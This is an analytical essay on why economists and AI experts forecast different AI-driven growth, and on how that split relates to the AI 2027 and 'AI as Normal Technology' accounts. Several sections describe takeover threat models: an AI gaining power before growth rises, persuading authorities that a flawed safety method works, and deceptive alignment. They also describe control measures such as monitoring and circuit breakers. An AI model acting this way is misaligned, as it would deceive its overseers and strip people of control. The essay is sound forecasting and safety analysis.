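Cunningham and Karger's survey team are explaining different gaps. Cunningham compares published numbers, such as Acemoglu's estimate for today's tools and the forecasts of people who expect machines to replace all labour. These are based on different assumptions about AI, so Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu's scepticism and Trammell and Korinek's optimism are partly compatible. Their calculation covers people who answered the same questions about the same scenarios, and it can't explain the views of people outside the sample. About 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, before removing duplicates, produced 27 usable responses, and the researchers say they may have missed the most extreme beliefs in the industry.

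Economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts move further apart when both groups assume the same scenario. If they disagreed only about AI, their forecasts should converge. Without an assumed scenario, the median forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.5% for economists and 3.0% for AI experts.

| Scenario | Economists, growth in the late 2040s | AI experts, growth in the late 2040s | Difference in points |
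|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 1.2 |
| Rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.8 |

Economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts differ more for more capable AI, as one would expect if they disagree about how much growth a given AI produces. What happens after 2030 is an open question, though, and AI experts may expect more progress over the following twenty years, which could explain some of the difference.

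The same logic applies, more roughly, to the more extreme forecasts. A median economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise the growth forecast for the late 2040s from 2.5% to 3.5% a year. Amodei has spoken of 10% to 15%. Accepting the survey's most optimistic view of AI would therefore close one point of a gap of at least 7.5 points. The remaining 6.5 or more must come from a different view of the economy, or from expecting AI well beyond the rapid scenario, which already includes AI that can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

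The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because economists and AI researchers draw the line between capabilities and economics in different places. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes competence at tasks from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In its model, copies of one AI share the same weaknesses, so a team of people with different strengths can outcompete an AI that is more competent than any of them. Capabilities can therefore rise quickly across many fields with little economic change. An economist would call that a fact about how firms work, while an AI researcher might say that an AI that can't coordinate isn't yet very capable.

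Disagreement about research is also hard to classify as being about AI's abilities or about the economy. Coey attributes the split largely to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously limit growth, but his suggestion that AI could make new ideas easier to find concerns both.

### The survey question that would decide it

The best test would be to describe one AI precisely and ask economists with low published forecasts and AI company leaders with high ones how fast the economy would grow with it. Cunningham notes that there is no standard way to define capabilities, and that terms like "transformative AI" are vague. He thinks the best concrete measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One could then ask both groups how fast the economy would grow once AI can do a task that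 takes a person a month.

That index mostly covers software work, so the question would also have to describe robots. It would need the number of AI workers too. The survey's scenarios don't say how many copies of the AI exist, and in GATE the growth comes mainly from their number. One version could read:

> Suppose that from 2031 AI can do any computer task that takes a skilled person a month, as reliably as that person and at a tenth of the cost. Robots can do nine tenths of manual tasks on the same terms. There is enough hardware to run 100 million AI workers, and AI improves no further. What will average US GDP growth be from 2031 to 2040?

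Respondents would then answer again for a world in which AI keeps improving at a stated rate, and give the probability of each world. The researchers shouldn't cap the answers. They should also show only half of the respondents a chart of past growth, because Karger and colleagues suspect that the historical data in their survey may have pulled forecasts towards the trend.

Cunningham would be right if the two groups predicted similar growth rates in each scenario but gave the scenarios very different probabilities. If economists predicted 4% growth in the scenario where AI stops improving and AI company leaders predicted 15%, the disagreement would be about the economy. If the groups agreed on that scenario and differed only on the one where AI keeps improving, they would be disagreeing about the feedback from AI to further research, and neither explanation would fit well on its own.

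## Whether the split matches the one between fearing an AI takeover and seeing AI as normal technology

Two widely discussed accounts of AI's future disagree about both growth and control. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), AI transforms the economy within a few years and may escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades and remain under human control. How fast the economy changes and whether people keep control are separate questions, although these accounts can make them look like one. Someone can expect slow growth and still worry about catastrophe.

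### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that people can treat it as a tool, that its effects will come gradually, and that controlling it requires no drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI will matter little.

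*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the spread of AI into four steps. Companies improve the models, developers turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit, so a leap in the models doesn't produce a leap in output. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because the practice had to happen safely on real roads.

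Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. If AI use rose to half of all work hours over ten years and the gain per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 12.5%, or about 1.2 points a year. Better models would increase the gain per hour, but the share of hours would still depend on how fast people and firms change their habits.

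Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, and they consider their expectations for its effect on work to be towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. But they think automated tasks will become cheap and people will move to tasks that are still scarce, many of which will involve instructing and supervising AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capabilities give AI more power, and more power could let it escape human control. People who fear a takeover doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making AI act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, with methods such as audits, monitoring, giving each system only the access it needs, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit.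 They expect firms to adopt most of these for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

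### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors expect superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In their scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. A year later, a new model triples the pace. It is nearly as good as the best human engineers at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing which ones to run. By the end of 2027, AI outperforms people at every task.

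The wider economy changes later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, has most of the economy automated by about 2029. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the same blog, Alexander distinguishes shortages of compute, which slow AI progress, from factory building times and regulations, which slow automation. If better software alone can overcome the compute shortages, AI can become superhuman while building times and regulations still hold the economy back.

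In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and the stock market rises by 30%. That revenue is roughly 0.1% of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion, so GDP statistics would give almost no warning a year before AI surpasses people.

Even in this scenario, the gains from software run out. The paper supposes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and that AI then makes algorithmic progress 100 times as fast. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it reached a limit. That would make the model between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper to train within weeks.

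*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, according to a summary of the scenario, the most advanced AI serves a committee of company leaders and government officials, who release it to the public and set off a period of rapid growth.

The authors had considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, although their median dates were later. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

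### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, researchers from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Much of the agreement depends on how the statement defines strong AGI, which is AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper, including learning new things and working without supervision. Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until roughly that point. They also agree that if companies deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. None of them thinks strong AGI is likely before 2029, and they expect people to still be doing most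 of the work early that year.

US growth of 2.5% through 2028 would therefore fit both accounts. It would be evidence against forecasts of a boom by then, but it would provide little evidence about whether a takeover is likely in the 2030s.

The forecasts diverge after that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone, because AI would have to learn from real-world use, which takes time. According to the scenario, AI that automates its own research could reach strong AGI much sooner, and more likely than not will do so within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

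Both groups also say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own. They disagree about which safeguards will work later. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect other safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential.

### Four combinations of growth and control

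Narayanan and Kapoor write that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't especially hard. But both arguments depend on the premise that superintelligence, at least as people usually describe it, is either incoherent or impossible, so anyone who rejects that premise has a reason to doubt both.

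The table sorts people and works by their answers to the two questions.

| | People keep control | People may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **The economy changes over decades** | Narayanan and Kapoor | Charles Jones, who thinks the risk justifies heavy spending |
| **The economy changes within years** | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*; Erdil and Besiroglu, with reservations | The race ending of *AI 2027* |

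Erdil and Besiroglu fit their cell only loosely, because they discuss alignment only as a possible obstacle to growth and don't forecast whether people would stay in control. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 fits better, but in that ending a small committee controls the AI, and most people have as little say as they would under a takeover.

Jones, whose model of weak links keeps growth modest for decades, argued in a 2025 working paper for spending to reduce the risk of death from AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. US economists commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American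 produces in a year. Spending that removed the whole risk would therefore be worth about a tenth of GDP a year for ten years. Real spending would remove only part of the risk, but Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

His calculation depends only on a small chance of a catastrophe and some way to reduce it, so it holds even without an economic boom. His two positions are also compatible, because weak links limit production far more than they limit destruction. Only a few things have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo noted in 2020 that dozens of governments and other groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up the world economy.

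The views in the table don't divide by profession. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who expect slow change, and Jones is an economist who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

### How people could lose control before growth rises

In December 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth statistics give poor warning of an AI takeover. He was answering forecasters who define transformative AI by its effect on growth, as many still do. He cared more about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

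Faster growth and the point of no return both require certain AI capabilities and time for them to take effect. Kokotajlo sees no reason why either the capabilities or the delays should be the same for both. For example, AI able to speed up growth might arrive in year 0, and AI able to take power in year 2. If firms take eight years to adopt the first kind and the second kind takes two years to gain power, people lose control in year 4, and growth rises in year 8.

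One reason to expect this order is that new AI capabilities tend to be very expensive at first. AI must be cheaper than people before it can replace many of them, but a political faction could gain a great deal from a single brilliant adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run. Another reason is that faster growth takes time, because it requires new products, tests and factories, and new firms have to compete with established ones. Wars are often quicker, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics can be quicker still.

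An AI might not need to conquer anything if its developers used a flawed safety method, because it would only have to persuade the authorities that the method worked. Presumably many respected people would already think so, and the AI could support them. Kokotajlo lists several other routes, including rival superpowers that keep their best AI off the market, and persuasive AI that damages public debate until people can no longer govern the technology.

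Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't speed up noticeably until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. In the comments on a copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on another forum, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his points still held.

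One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can take over, so its economic effects should show up first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth may require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could also have the skills to take over in at least one way.

The weak-links argument supports him. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, making 30% of tasks free raises output by at most 17% if displaced workers stay idle, and by at most 66% if they all move to other tasks. Spread over fifteen years, that adds between 1 and 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. The lower figure would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. If economists are right that bottlenecks will hold growth down, growth will be a less reliable warning sign.

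Kokotajlo doesn't claim to have shown that the point of no return will come before growth speeds up, and he thinks it could come at the same time or years later. He considers the stock-market value of the leading AI projects a better indicator than GDP, because they could become very valuable well before output rises. But share prices also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whether slow adoption also limits AI's power

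Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, arise when organisations deploy AI rather than when laboratories develop it. If so, the obstacles that delay growth would also delay any danger. Before a hospital or bank lets an AI make important decisions, the AI has to prove reliable at less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks.

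This is a good argument against fearing an AI that is clumsy or too literal. It is weaker against fearing one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop cooperating, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem that developers can manage, because AI also helps to detect deception and developers can examine a system's internal workings.

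The argument also fits some users of AI better than others. In the scenario, the US Defense Department adopts AI slowly because of its bureaucracy, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenBrain immediately uses each new model for its own research, with no outside customer or regulator to satisfy. Real AI companies do something similar. Anthropic's staff say Claude has made them four times as productive, while most US firms still don't use AI. Slow adoption by insurers and hospitals is weak evidence of how much access AI has inside the companies that build it.

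Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Several of Kokotajlo's takeover scenarios involve armies or governments, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reply doesn't cover those scenarios.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would struggle to persuade people to give it power, and Kokotajlo's quickest routes to a takeover would become much less likely. Their prediction is limited to persuasion that requires a sacrifice. In one test they discuss, people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, but they point out that people often donate to charity anyway.

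The AI Futures Project disputes six of the essay's claims. By its account, three concern the pace and limits of AI, including slow adoption, and three concern safety, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. Even the strongest critics of the normal-technology view therefore need separate arguments about growth and about control.

### Why forecasts of growth and of catastrophe may go together

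The best evidence on whether the two splits match would come from asking the same people about both growth and catastrophe. Karger and colleagues' six main findings cover AI progress, growth, jobs, wealth and policy, but none links growth forecasts to fears of a takeover. Published forecasts can't replace such a survey, because people who write about AI's future for a living are likely to hold unusually strong views on both subjects.

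A correlation would also be hard to interpret. Suppose two people both think very capable AI would have a 60% chance of bringing explosive growth and a 20% chance of taking over. One thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the other thinks it has a 10% chance.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of very capable AI | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of explosive growth | 30% | 6% |
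| Chance of a takeover | 10% | 2% |

If a survey asked only for the last two rows, the person who expected more growth would also fear takeover more. The two people would seem to disagree about how the economy works and how controllable AI is, although they agree on both. A useful survey would ask how likely very capable AI is, and then how much growth and risk of losing control to expect if it arrives.

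Hopes of an economic boom and fears of extinction both push interest rates up, so rates can't show whether the same investors hold both beliefs.

### What measurement could settle

The two groups disagree about how fast AI is spreading today, partly because they count different things. ChatGPT grew very quickly at first, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it then apparently took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In surveys of US doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Regular figures on the share of work hours done with AI, and on what people use it for, would settle much of this disagreement.

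Researchers could also measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario's figures are 1.5 times in early 2026 and three times in January 2027, which are specific enough to check. But they cover the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, whereas the published figures, such as those from METR's survey of technical workers, mostly describe how productive people feel. An AI company could test the scenario by comparing its algorithmic progress with and without AI help.

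According to the joint statement, neither group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still sometimes failed at a simple task like booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect developers to fix such failures within about ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the fixes to take much longer.

The choice of historical precedent is harder to settle with data. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, a tool that took decades to change how people worked. Kokotajlo compares it with the European empires, whose victims faced other people with plans of their own. These precedents lead to opposite conclusions about whether people would keep control of AI, and both can fit the slow growth before 2029.

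Which precedent fits AI depends on whether AI can learn new work as people do. Electric motors couldn't, so workers whose tasks they took over could move to others. By the joint statement's definition, strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no other tasks to move to. Researchers can test part of this by giving an AI system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job and timing how long each takes to learn to do it well.
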